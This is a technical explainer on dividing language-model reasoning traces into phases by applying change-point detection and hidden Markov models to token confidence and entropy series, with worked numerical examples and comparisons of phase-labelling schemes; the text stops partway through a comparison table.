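# Segmenting language model reasoning into phases from confidence and entropy over time

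## What are reasoning phases, and what is a confidence time series?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. It writes the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers use these probabilities to calculate confidence (how sure the model is) or entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) at each position, and follow the values along the trace as a time series.

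A phase is a stretch of a reasoning trace with one function, such as setting out a plan, carrying out a calculation, checking a result, or abandoning an approach and going back to an earlier point. In the invented trace below, the model works out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both.

| | Sentence | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I will count the multiples of 3 and of 5 and combine the two counts. | planning |
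| 2 | Up to 100 there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | computing |
| 3 | So the total is 33 + 20 = 53. | computing |
| 4 | Let me try the same method on the numbers from 1 to 15. | checking |
| 5 | It gives 5 + 3 = 8, but listing them by hand gives only 6. | checking |
| 6 | Wait, 15 is on both lists, so simply adding the counts is wrong. | backtracking |
| 7 | I should take the multiples of 15 off each list before adding. | planning |
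| 8 | There are 6 of them, so the answer is 27 + 14 = 41. | computing |

Even in this toy example, some labels are debatable. Sentence 5 checks by computing, so it could take either label, and sentence 7 could count as the end of the backtracking that starts in sentence 6. Labelling schemes differ in how they treat such cases.

Anyone can label eight sentences by reading them, but real traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports average lengths from about 6,000 tokens, for one model on graduate-level science questions, to about 22,600, for another on competition mathematics. A person or a second model has to read all of that to label it. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*,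 faced a similar problem in labeling whether each step was correct. Such labels require human annotators or a specially trained model. Zhao had neither, and had to judge every step by whether the final answer was right. The probabilities take no extra computation, because the model already computes them to pick each token.

Phases might therefore be found from the confidence and entropy values alone, without reading the text. Two methods can divide a series of these values into segments. Change-point detection looks for positions where the statistical behaviour of the series changes. A hidden Markov model assumes that an unseen state determines the distribution of the observed values, and that this state changes with fixed probabilities.

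Segments can be judged by whether they match the phases. In the example, a boundary should fall between sentences 5 and 6, and sentences 2, 3 and 8 should be in the same class. Segments can also be judged by whether a monitor, an automated system that watches a model's reasoning and raises an alarm or steps in, can rely on them. The two results can differ, because segments that match no named phase might still give warning of a failing trace, and accurate segments might arrive too late for the monitor to act on.

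### From a distribution to a number

The model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores $z_t$ at position $t$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}(z_t / T)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. Suppose the vocabulary has just four tokens, and their probabilities at the start of sentence 4 are 0.70 for "So", 0.20 for "Let", 0.08 for "Wait" and 0.02 for "Now". The model draws at random from this distribution and gets "Let".

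The simplest measure is the log-probability of the token drawn,

$$\ell_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. With natural logarithms, "Let" scores −1.61. Had the model drawn "So", the score would have been −0.36. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) follows exactly this quantity through a whole response. With the sign reversed it goes by the name of surprisal, the term that Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, take over from the study of human language.

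Token entropy uses the entire distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_t(j) \log p_t(j)$$

The entropy for the four candidates is 0.85 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token drawn from it. It is 0.85 whether the model writes "So" or "Let", and it can be quite different where the same word appears elsewhere in the trace. Entropy also depends on temperature. If the probabilities above come from a temperature of 1, the same scores at a temperature of 0.5 give an entropy of only 0.33.

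A third measure comes from a method called DeepConf, which picks out promising traces by their confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, take the $k$ most likely tokens at a position and average their log-probabilities, with the sign reversed:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t(j)$$

With $k = 4$ the example gives 2.10. A high value means that the model is sure, and Mallappa (2026) explains why in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* When nearly all the probability sits on one candidate, the others have tiny probabilities, and their very negative logarithms raise the value. Comparing the example with a flatter and a sharper distribution shows the effect.

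| Probabilities of the four candidates | Log-probability of the top candidate | Token entropy | Averaged confidence, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.85 | 2.10 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 3.46 |

In the bottom row, the top candidate contributes almost nothing to the 3.46. The measure reflects how firmly the model has ruled out the other candidates, so the choice of $k$ matters. At $k = 1$, the formula reverses its meaning, giving 1.39 for the flat distribution and 0.03 for the sharp one. Mallappa uses $k = 20$.

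Papers don't name these quantities consistently. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, calls the average of $C_t$ over a whole output "mean log confidence" and uses "average trace confidence" and "self-certainty" as synonyms. It computes entropy over only the top $k$ tokens. With $k = 2$, the example's entropy would be 0.57 instead of 0.85.

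### Three series that share a name

A plot of "entropy over the course of reasoning" may show any of three things. The most direct is per-token entropy, a jagged series in which over half the values are close to zero.

Fu and colleagues smooth the series by averaging token confidence over a sliding window of, for example, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and entropy can be averaged the same way. Windows this long are far too coarse to show phases like those in the example. Sentence 6 is perhaps 20 tokens long, about 1% of the larger window, and the whole example would fit inside that window many times over. Mallappa found that 44% of the answered traces on one set of competition problems, and 75% on a set of school problems, were shorter than 2,048 tokens. Averaging over a window of that size reduces each of those traces to a single number instead of a series.

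Gwak and colleagues average over steps instead. They split the trace at blank lines and take the mean token entropy of each piece. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* uses windows that cover a fixed number of tokens at the start or end of the response, or a set percentage of the response. Its "phases of generation" are early and late positions, regardless of the role the text there plays in the reasoning.

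Answer entropy, by contrast, measures the model's uncertainty about its final answer, and obtaining it requires interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer early. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) formalizes this. After each piece of reasoning $k$, the model has a distribution $p_k$ over final answers, given the question and the trace so far. Answer entropy is the entropy of $p_k$, and the sequence $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_K$ describes how the answer develops. Researchers can't observe $p_k$ directly, so they estimate or approximate it in several ways.

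Zhao samples five completions of up to 150 tokens each after every step and computes the entropy of the answers' frequencies. The entropy ranges from zero, when all five answers agree, to 1.61, when all five differ. With five samples, the entropy can take only seven values, so the series moves in coarse jumps. The procedure takes about 1,500 tokens per question, on traces of at most 512 tokens.

Xu and colleagues append a phrase such as "The answer is", let the model complete it once, and average the token entropy over the answer. They report that ordinary generation took 504 seconds in total, while a version that probes for answers and stops early took 419 seconds, only because the model wrote fewer tokens. The probing version took about 3% longer per token of reasoning, so a monitor that probes without stopping generation would add that time and save none.

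*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) uses the approximation that needs the least compute. It inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking and measures the entropy of the next token. This takes one pass through the model, about as much compute as generating one more token, and under 0.1 seconds even with 8,000 tokens of context. It measures uncertainty about the first token after the marker, which may differ from uncertainty about the answer. The paper offers possible reasons why this works so well, but no proof. It also found that token entropy inside the reasoning was much noisier and had no clear relation to accuracy.

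| Series | Values | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token entropy | one per token | none | token probabilities |
| Entropy averaged over a window or step | one per window or step | an average | token probabilities |
| Answer entropy from sampled answers | one per step | several answers per step | ability to resume from a partial trace |
| Answer entropy from one forced answer | one per step | one short answer per step | the same, plus token probabilities |
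| Entropy after the end-of-thinking marker | one per step | about one token per step | the same, plus token probabilities |

Answer entropy and token entropy can move differently over the same sentence. After sentence 3 of the example, a model forced to answer would probably say 53 nearly every time, so answer entropy would be low even though 53 is wrong. After sentence 6 the answers would scatter, and after sentence 8 they would settle on 41. Token entropy may be close to zero in the middle of "33 + 20 = 53" simply because the sum allows only one continuation, and it may rise at the start of a closing remark because there are many ways to phrase one. A fall in answer entropy is thus evidence that the answer has settled, but it is not enough alone to distinguish planning, computing and checking.

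### Who can obtain the numbers

A modest budget is enough to record all of these series for a model whose weights are public. Mallappa recorded the top 20 log-probabilities at every position of 22 million tokens, which a small model generated in 84 minutes on one graphics card.

Whether a company's API provides the data for a confidence time series depends on the company. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* returns up to 20 log-probabilities per token and has a separate field for the log-probabilities of reasoning tokens. That is enough to compute averaged confidence with $k = 20$, but only a truncated entropy. The API gives tokens outside the top 20 a placeholder value of −9999, and leaving one such value in a 2,048-token window lowers the mean log-probability by almost 5.

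OpenAI gives users a summary of the reasoning but withholds the raw tokens. Its API also rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models, according to an error message quoted in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* Anthropic likewise returns at most a summary of its Claude models' reasoning. Both companies can still compute confidence and entropy for their own models, so the restrictions affect only outside monitors.

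A partial workaround is to have a second, open model read the trace and supply the probabilities. Wang, McInerney and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter model, and a 4-billion-parameter model to do the same for Claude 3.7. The probabilities then measure the second model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the trace, and the second model still needs the full text of the trace.

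Some monitors also use the vectors that the network computes internally at each token. Wang, McInerney and colleagues note that these require deeper access than the logits do. Many papers call these vectors "hidden states", but the same term is used for the states of a hidden Markov model, which can be inferred without access to the network's internals. Below, "activations" means the network's internal vectors, and "latent state" means the state that a hidden Markov or similar model infers from the series.

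## How do change-point and hidden Markov methods divide a series?

Change-point detection only marks the boundaries between segments. A hidden Markov model also sorts the segments into classes, because the same latent state can return later in the series. In the invented trace, sentences 2, 3 and 8 should share a state.

A short series is enough to follow both methods by hand. Suppose that eight consecutive steps of another trace have these mean token entropies, in nats:

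1.3, 1.0, 0.4, 1.1, 1.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2

Most people would say that the level drops after the fifth step and that the 0.4 at step 3 is a temporary dip. The calculations below use a standard deviation of 0.4 for entropy throughout. Methods that require the two levels in advance use normal distributions with mean 1.2 before the drop and 0.3 after it.

### Dividing a finished trace

Offline detection works on the complete series. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual approach, which is to choose the number of changes $m$ and their positions $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_m$ so as to minimise

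$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(y_{(\tau_{i-1}+1):\tau_i}) + \beta m$$

The cost $C$ measures how badly the values in a segment fit a single distribution, and is usually twice the negative log-likelihood. The penalty $\beta$ is added to the total for each change. Without a penalty, minimizing the total would put a boundary between every two adjacent values that differ, because a segment containing only one value fits perfectly.

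With the standard deviation fixed at 0.4, the cost of a segment is the sum of squared deviations from its own mean, divided by 0.16, leaving out a constant that is the same for every segmentation. A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), $\beta = p \log n$ for $n$ values and $p$ extra parameters per change. Each change here adds two parameters, a mean and a position, so $\beta = 2 \log 8 = 4.16$.

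| Segments | Misfit | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 8.63 | 0 | 8.63 |
| 1–5, 6–8 | 3.42 | 4.16 | 7.58 |
| 1–2, 3, 4–5, 6–8 | 0.60 | 12.48 | 13.08 |

One change after step 5 gives the lowest total. Separating the dip too would improve the fit by 2.81, but it requires two more boundaries, which add 8.32 to the penalty. If the penalty were below about 1.4 per change, the dip would become its own segment. The number of segments therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls a smoothing parameter. If researchers adjust $\beta$ until the number of segments roughly matches the number of phases they expect, they can't cite that number as evidence for the phases.

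Eight values allow 128 segmentations, few enough to try them all, but the count doubles with every further value. Binary segmentation takes a short cut. It finds the best single change, splits the series there, and repeats the search in each half until no further split is worth its penalty. This is fast, but an early split can rule out the best overall solution. An exact search instead computes the lowest cost $F(s)$ for the first $s$ values from the results for shorter series:

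$$F(s) = \min_{t<s} \left[ F(t) + C(y_{(t+1):s}) + \beta \right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the last change before $s$. A trace of 20,000 tokens requires about 200 million comparisons. PELT, the algorithm of Killick and colleagues, discards any position $t$ that can never again be the best last change. The result is still exact, and under mild conditions the expected computing time grows linearly with the length of the series. One condition is that longer series contain proportionally more changes, which is plausible for phases in a reasoning trace.

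### Probabilities for the place of a change

A single best segmentation gives no indication of how certain its boundaries are. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for each possible position and update it with the data. For one change at an unknown position $\tau$, the posterior is

$$P(\tau = t \mid y) \propto \pi_t \, p(y \mid \tau = t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the prior probability of position $t$. If all eight steps are equally likely beforehand and the two distributions are as above, the low stretch begins at step 6 with a probability of 69%, at step 7 with 17%, and at steps 3 and 5 with about 5% each.

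Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification*, turn such probabilities into a credible set by adding positions, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. In the example, the 95% set contains steps 3, 5, 6 and 7. A label that put the boundary at step 7 would therefore be compatible with the data, even though the single best estimate is step 6.

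For series with several changes, Berlind and colleagues combine many single-change models to produce a credible set for each change. Their proof of accuracy covers a series with one change. The error in the estimated position of that change is within a factor of about $\log T$ of the best achievable for independent values, and about $\log^2 T$ for dependent values, where $T$ is the length of the series.

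The Bayesian approach also works while the series is still growing. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last change. When a new value arrives, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The algorithm weights each possibility by how well the values in that run predicted the new one, and by the prior probability of a change, $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the expected gap between changes. In an example with well-drilling measurements, Adams and MacKay set $\lambda$ to 250. For a reasoning trace, choosing $\lambda$ means guessing the average length of a phase.

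A monitor may only need to detect whether any change has happened yet. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) does this with a Bayes factor, which is the average likelihood of the data with a change divided by their likelihood without one. If every position where the change could start gets the same weight, the Bayes factor in the example is 3.0 after step 3, 0.04 after step 5 and 206 after step 8. Yang and colleagues raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, which they set by running the method on data without a change. To keep the work per step constant, they merge neighbouring candidate positions that imply similar values after the change.

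### Raising an alarm with CUSUM

CUSUM is the classical online method, and Xu and colleagues apply it to answer entropy. It needs a distribution $f_0$ for the values before the change and a distribution $f_1$ for those after it. Each new value $x_i$ contributes a log-likelihood ratio,

$$Z_i = \log \frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)},$$

which is positive when the value fits $f_1$ better than $f_0$. For the two normal distributions in the example, $Z = 4.22 - 5.625x$, so entropies below 0.75 count as evidence for a drop. The method adds up the evidence but never lets the sum fall below zero:

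$$S_i = \max(0, \; S_{i-1} + Z_i), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

It raises an alarm as soon as $S_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. Here $h = \log 100 = 4.6$.

| Step | Entropy | Z | S | Below a fixed cut-off of 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | −3.09 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.41 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.97 | 1.97 | **yes** |
| 4 | 1.1 | −1.97 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 1.2 | −2.53 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | no |
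| 7 | 0.3 | 2.53 | 3.94 | yes |
| 8 | 0.2 | 3.09 | **7.03** | yes |

The dip at step 3 adds 1.97 to the sum, which the next value cancels. The alarm comes at step 8, when three low values in a row have raised the sum to 7.03. A fixed cut-off at 0.45 triggers an alarm at step 3, before the change. Without the floor at zero, the sum would fall with every high value, and after a long stretch of high entropy it would take many low values to bring it back to zero.

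The cut-off is simpler, and it would detect the real change at step 7, one step before CUSUM. However, 3% of values from the earlier distribution fall below 0.45, so it would give a false alarm every 33 steps on average. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that CUSUM improves most on single-value rules when the change is small. For a shift of only 0.75 standard deviations, with both methods set to average 1,000 steps between false alarms, the cut-off needs about 104 steps to detect the change and CUSUM needs about 17.

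One of CUSUM's two guarantees is that, if no change occurs, the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least $e^h$, or 100 in the example. Xie and colleagues explain that the times to false alarm follow roughly an exponential distribution, so with an average of 100, the chance of a false alarm is 39% within 50 steps and 63% within 100. Lowering that chance to 5% over 100 steps requires an average of about 1,950 steps and a threshold of 7.6.

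The guarantee for the delay depends on how different the two distributions are. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(f_1 \| f_0) = \int f_1(x) \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} \, dx,$$

which is the average of $Z$ after the change. For large thresholds the expected delay is about $h / D(f_1 \| f_0)$. In the example the divergence is 2.53, so the formula gives 1.8 steps at a threshold of 4.6 and 3.0 steps at 7.6. Making false alarms almost twenty times rarer thus costs little more than one step of delay. If the divergence were 0.1, the same improvement would cost about 30 steps.

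CUSUM also has the shortest possible delay under a criterion the statistician Gary Lorden proposed in 1971: the average delay in the worst case, over all positions of the change and all possible data before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Lorden proved no method with the same average time to false alarm does better than CUSUM as that time becomes very long. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Moustakides later showed that this holds exactly, not only in the limit.

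All of this assumes that $f_0$ and $f_1$ are correct and that values are independent before and after the change. CUSUM is also designed to detect one change in one direction. To follow a trace through several phases, a monitor would have to restart it after each alarm, with a new pair of distributions for each kind of transition. When the distribution after the change is unknown, a variant of CUSUM uses the candidate distribution that fits best, but it usually loses the simple step-by-step update.

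### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model combines transition probabilities $\gamma_{ij}$, the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ at the next step, with emission distributions, which describe the values to expect in each state. An emission distribution might be a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each observed value depends only on the state at that moment (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017, *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*).

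The usual way to fit the model is expectation-maximisation, which alternates two calculations from a starting guess:

1. With the current parameters, compute the probability of each state at each position, given the whole series.
2. With these probabilities as weights, re-estimate the mean and spread of each state and the transition probabilities.

Every round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged. The procedure can stop at a local maximum, so it helps to repeat it from different starting guesses. Pohle and colleagues, who maximised the likelihood numerically instead, used 150 starting points for every model.

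After fitting, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states. Suppose that in the example state 1 has the higher entropy distribution, state 2 has the lower, and each state continues with probability 0.9. Each switch reduces the log-likelihood by $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ compared with staying. Assigning step 3 to state 2 would improve the fit by 1.97, but the two extra switches would carry a penalty of 4.39. Switching at step 6 improves the fit by 7.03, which exceeds the penalty of 2.20. The most probable sequence is therefore 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, which has the same boundary that the offline method found. If the probability of staying were 0.6, the penalty for two switches would be only 0.81, and the dip at step 3 would count as a brief visit to state 2.

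Viterbi decoding uses the complete series, which a monitor doesn't have while the model is still writing. Given only the first three values, the same hidden Markov model (with a 0.9 probability of staying in the current state and both states equally likely at the start) assigns a 52% probability to state 2 at step 3. Only the later values show that the dip was temporary. Results from decoding finished traces may therefore look better than what a monitor could achieve in real time.

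Hidden Markov models and Bayesian change-point detection are closely related. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) points out that Adams and MacKay's update is essentially the standard calculation for a hidden Markov model, with the run length as the hidden state. In practice, the change-point model gives each new segment fresh parameters, while a hidden Markov model reuses the same few states.

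### How long a state lasts

The probability $p$ that a state continues at the next step fixes its average length. Every run lasts at least one step. With probability $p$ it then continues, and because the model has no memory of how long the run has lasted, the expected remainder is as long as a whole new run. The mean run $m$ therefore satisfies $m = 1 + pm$, which gives

$$m = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

If a hidden Markov model stays in its current state with probability $p$ at each step, the mean run at $p = 0.9$ is 10 steps. With one token per step, a mean run of 20 tokens, the length of a sentence, requires $p = 0.95$, and a phase of 300 tokens requires about 0.997. The probability of a run of exactly $k$ steps is $p^{k-1}(1-p)$. This is a geometric distribution, so the most common length is always one step, and at $p = 0.9$, 27% of runs last three steps or fewer. The geometric distribution therefore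 poorly describes phases such as checking, which presumably take at least a clause or two.

In *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026) fitted hidden Markov models to emotion scores from 57 medical consultations and ran into the problem of short runs. States in the ordinary model lasted 3.04 utterances on average. A "sticky" version, which gives extra prior weight to staying in the same state, raised the average to 9.66. Under the formula above, the probability of staying rises from about 0.67 to 0.90. The longer runs come at least partly from the added weight, so their length alone is weak evidence that emotional phases last that long.

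A hidden semi-Markov model replaces the geometric distribution of run lengths with an explicit one for each state. It could make 40 tokens the most likely length for a run of checking and rule out runs of one token. According to Pohle and colleagues, this takes considerably more computation.

In a switching linear model, each state has its own rule for how one value leads to the next:

$$x_t = a_s x_{t-1} + b_s + \text{noise}$$

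Here $s$ is the current state. Suppose that entropy has the same mean and spread in two phases, but changes slowly from step to step in one ($a_s = 0.9$) and jumps at random in the other ($a_s = 0$). The phases have identical emission distributions, so an ordinary hidden Markov model could not use those to tell them apart, but a switching model could use the difference in movement. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies a switching model to reasoning traces, with a persistent state that governs how a language model's activations change from sentence to sentence. Its input is activations, so it doesn't show what the same method would find in confidence or entropy.

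### Choosing the number of states

The user must decide how many states an ordinary hidden Markov model has. The common procedure is to fit models with two, three, four and more states and take the one with the lowest BIC:

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + p \log n$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the fitted model, $p$ now stands for its number of parameters, and $n$ is the length of the series. With normal emissions, two states have six parameters and three states have twelve, not counting the starting probabilities. For a series of 5,000 values, a third state must therefore raise the log-likelihood by about 26, or 0.005 per value. Even a slight mismatch between the model and the data can produce a gain that small.

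Pohle and colleagues tested this with simulated data. In each of several scenarios, they generated 100 series of 5,000 values from a process with two true states, then fitted ordinary models with two to five states.

| What the fitted model got wrong | BIC chose two states | BIC chose three states |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Shape of one emission distribution | 0% | 100% |
| Run lengths in one state | 0% | 100% |
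| Independence of values within a state | 5% | 95% |

The extra state captured structure that the model could not otherwise represent. Another criterion, integrated completed likelihood, selected two states in every series when the model's assumptions about run lengths or independence were wrong. But it favours states with clearly separate distributions and performs badly when the true states overlap. This is a concern for reasoning phases, which may well have similar entropies.

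BIC can also select too few states. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015), an analysis of how editors interact, tested BIC on new series of 10,731 values generated from a fitted eight-state model, and BIC always selected fewer than eight states. According to *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024), nobody has yet derived a theoretical justification for using BIC to choose the number of states in hidden Markov models. If BIC selected four states for a set of reasoning traces, this would not be good evidence for four phases.

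### Which assumptions token entropy breaks

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption for step averages but fits single-token values poorly. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues computed entropy for over a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote on competition mathematics problems. Of these values, 50.64% were below 0.01 and 20% were above 0.672. A normal distribution cannot have so many values near zero and such a long tail.

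In the CUSUM example, settings that work for step averages would typically raise an alarm within the first sentence when applied to tokens. A token with near-zero entropy gives $Z = 4.22$, so two in a row always push the sum past the threshold of 4.6. If half of all tokens have near-zero entropy and their positions are independent, the first such pair comes after about six tokens on average.

Methods that don't assume a normal distribution avoid this mistake. Xu and colleagues estimate both distributions for CUSUM from histograms, and *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) adapts PELT to a cost function that assumes no particular distribution. Averaging over the tokens in each step also helps, though less than the number of tokens suggests. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026)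 found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy. The average for a 20-token sentence therefore depends mostly on about eight tokens, and a single uncertain word can shift it noticeably.

Independence is doubtful as well, because each token's probabilities depend on the text before it, and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of that text. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and halves with each further token, the average of a long window has three times the variance it would have with independent values, and chance fluctuations look like changes. In simulations for *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), a detector without a correction for correlated noise could raise an alarm every time. Raising the threshold controls the false alarms but makes real changes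 harder to detect. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) set the false-positive rate at 1% for a method that ignores correlation and for one that models it. When the correlation was strong, the method that ignored it missed many more changes and located those it found less accurately.

Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, in which each value's likelihood is conditional on the values before it. This version needs a good model of the dependence. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) tested the effect of assuming correlation where there was none. The false assumption made little difference for large changes but could leave the detector unable to find small ones.

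Xu and colleagues argue that CUSUM is still reliable for answer entropy because a theorem shows that detectors of this type remain consistent under fairly weak conditions on the dependence between values. A consistent detector finds the change given enough data, but its average time to false alarm may no longer be at least $e^h$, so anyone building a monitor would have to measure false alarms on real traces.

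Token entropy also rises and falls several times within a sentence, whatever the sentence's phase. Wang and colleagues found that average entropy was highest at connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus", and lowest at word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. If the 20% of tokens with high entropy were scattered at random, runs of high values would average 1.25 tokens and runs of low values 5 tokens. A two-state hidden Markov model fitted to single tokens would probably separate connecting words from other tokens rather than planning from computing.

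Romano and Fearnhead (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, warn that standard methods can greatly overestimate the number of changes when the level drifts between abrupt changes or the noise is correlated. Their method allows for both. However, slow drift differs from the repeated peaks at connecting words. Averaging over whole sentences is simpler and removes these peaks, but makes it impossible to find a boundary inside a sentence.

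### Why the states have no names

In a fitted hidden Markov model, state 2 might have a mean entropy of 0.3 and last ten steps on average, but the output doesn't show whether that state corresponds to "checking". The state numbers are arbitrary because swapping two states along with their parameters leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a four-state model has 24 equally good numberings.

Researchers sometimes name the states before they look at any data. *ARES* (2025), which uses entropy to control how long a model reasons, assumes a high-entropy state of exploratory reasoning and a low-entropy state of "verbatim" text. It then derives how the length of a response should grow with the number of high-entropy tokens. Because the names are assumed, a correct prediction about length would not show that high-entropy stretches are exploratory.

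CUSUM cannot detect a change between two phases whose values have the same distribution. Suppose computing and checking both have entropies with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.4. Then $f_1 = f_0$, every $Z$ is zero, and the CUSUM sum never changes. Xu and colleagues note that no algorithm can reliably detect a change between identical distributions. A hidden Markov model could still separate the phases if their dynamics differed, for example if checking lasted longer or led to backtracking more often. If their dynamics are the same too, more data will not help, because every possible series is equally likely whichever phase comes first. Different phases could easily produce the same values. In the invented trace, sentences 3 and 5, "33 + 20 = 53" and "5 + 3 = 8", are both simple additions, but the first computes the answer and the second checks the method.

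Identical entropies can also arise from quite different situations. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) distinguishes three choices behind each token: whether to write a connecting or formatting token at all, which one to write, and what content to write otherwise. If $s$ is the probability of a connecting or formatting token, the entropy is the sum of three parts,

$$H = H(s) + s H^S + (1-s) H^C$$

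where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the first choice, $H^S$ the entropy among connecting and formatting tokens, and $H^C$ the entropy among content tokens. In an illustration from that work, a position between two thoughts has $s = 0.5$ and a content entropy of only 0.08, while a position in the middle of a computation has a content entropy of 1.34. If the entropy among connecting words is 1.21 at the first position, and the second has almost no chance of a connecting word, both have a total entropy of about 1.34. The full probabilities would distinguish them, but the single number does not.

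It is also unclear whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or just uncertainty, and studies conflict on whether low-entropy tokens carry syntax or meaning, according to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). So even when a state has clearly distinct entropy, it isn't obvious what to call it.

A hidden Markov model may also split one phase into several states. Pohle and colleagues show that a two-state model in which one state mixes two emission distributions is mathematically equivalent to a suitable model with three simple states, so both fit the data equally well. For example, if only some planning sentences start with a connecting word, the model could have two planning states or one planning state with a mixed distribution.

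Names for the states therefore have to come from outside the series. Ragu and Jonelagadda had a language model divide each conversation into labelled emotional phases, then paired the states with the labels in the way that gave the highest agreement. This pairing raises the agreement expected by chance. With two states and two labels, for example, the better of the two possible pairings always agrees on at least half of the positions, even if the states are random.

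## How are the true phases decided?

To test whether segments match phases, people or language models first read the trace and give each piece a label from a fixed list. The lists differ, and none of those below consists of just planning, computing, checking and backtracking.

### Which categories to use

One list of phases comes from mathematics education. In 1985, Alan Schoenfeld drew on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud about unfamiliar problems to divide problem solving into six kinds of episode: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies these episodes to traces from the model DeepSeek-R1 and adds Monitor, for interjections with no mathematical content, such as "Wait" or "Let me think". *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*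 (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven categories and adds Answer, for sentences that state a solution to the whole problem.

*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) distinguishes six behaviours: planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection and conclusion. A segment's label depends on its role in context. An equation is execution if the model has just derived it, fact if the model recalls it from general knowledge, and restatement if it repeats an earlier line. Reflection covers checking earlier work and revising it.

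Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, didn't write a list in advance. They derived one from the way sentences begin:

1. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, code and general knowledge.
2. They took the first three words of every sentence and kept the openings that occur in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks and contain only common words. This left 5,464 openings, such as "let me check".
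3. They turned each opening into a vector that represents its meaning, and grouped the vectors into seven clusters.
4. They started a new span at every sentence with one of these openings, and gave the span the label of the opening's cluster.

A language model then named the clusters, which Lee and colleagues call operators: Initiating, Qualifying, Grounding, Inferring, Hypothesizing, Backtracking and Constraining. All seven occur in every model and every benchmark. The table shows which categories in each scheme come closest to the four phases.

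| Phase | Schoenfeld's episodes | *Routes of Reasoning* | *ReasonOps* |
|---|---|---|---|
| planning | Plan | planning | Constraining, Initiating |
| computing | Implement, some of Analyze | execution | Grounding, Inferring |
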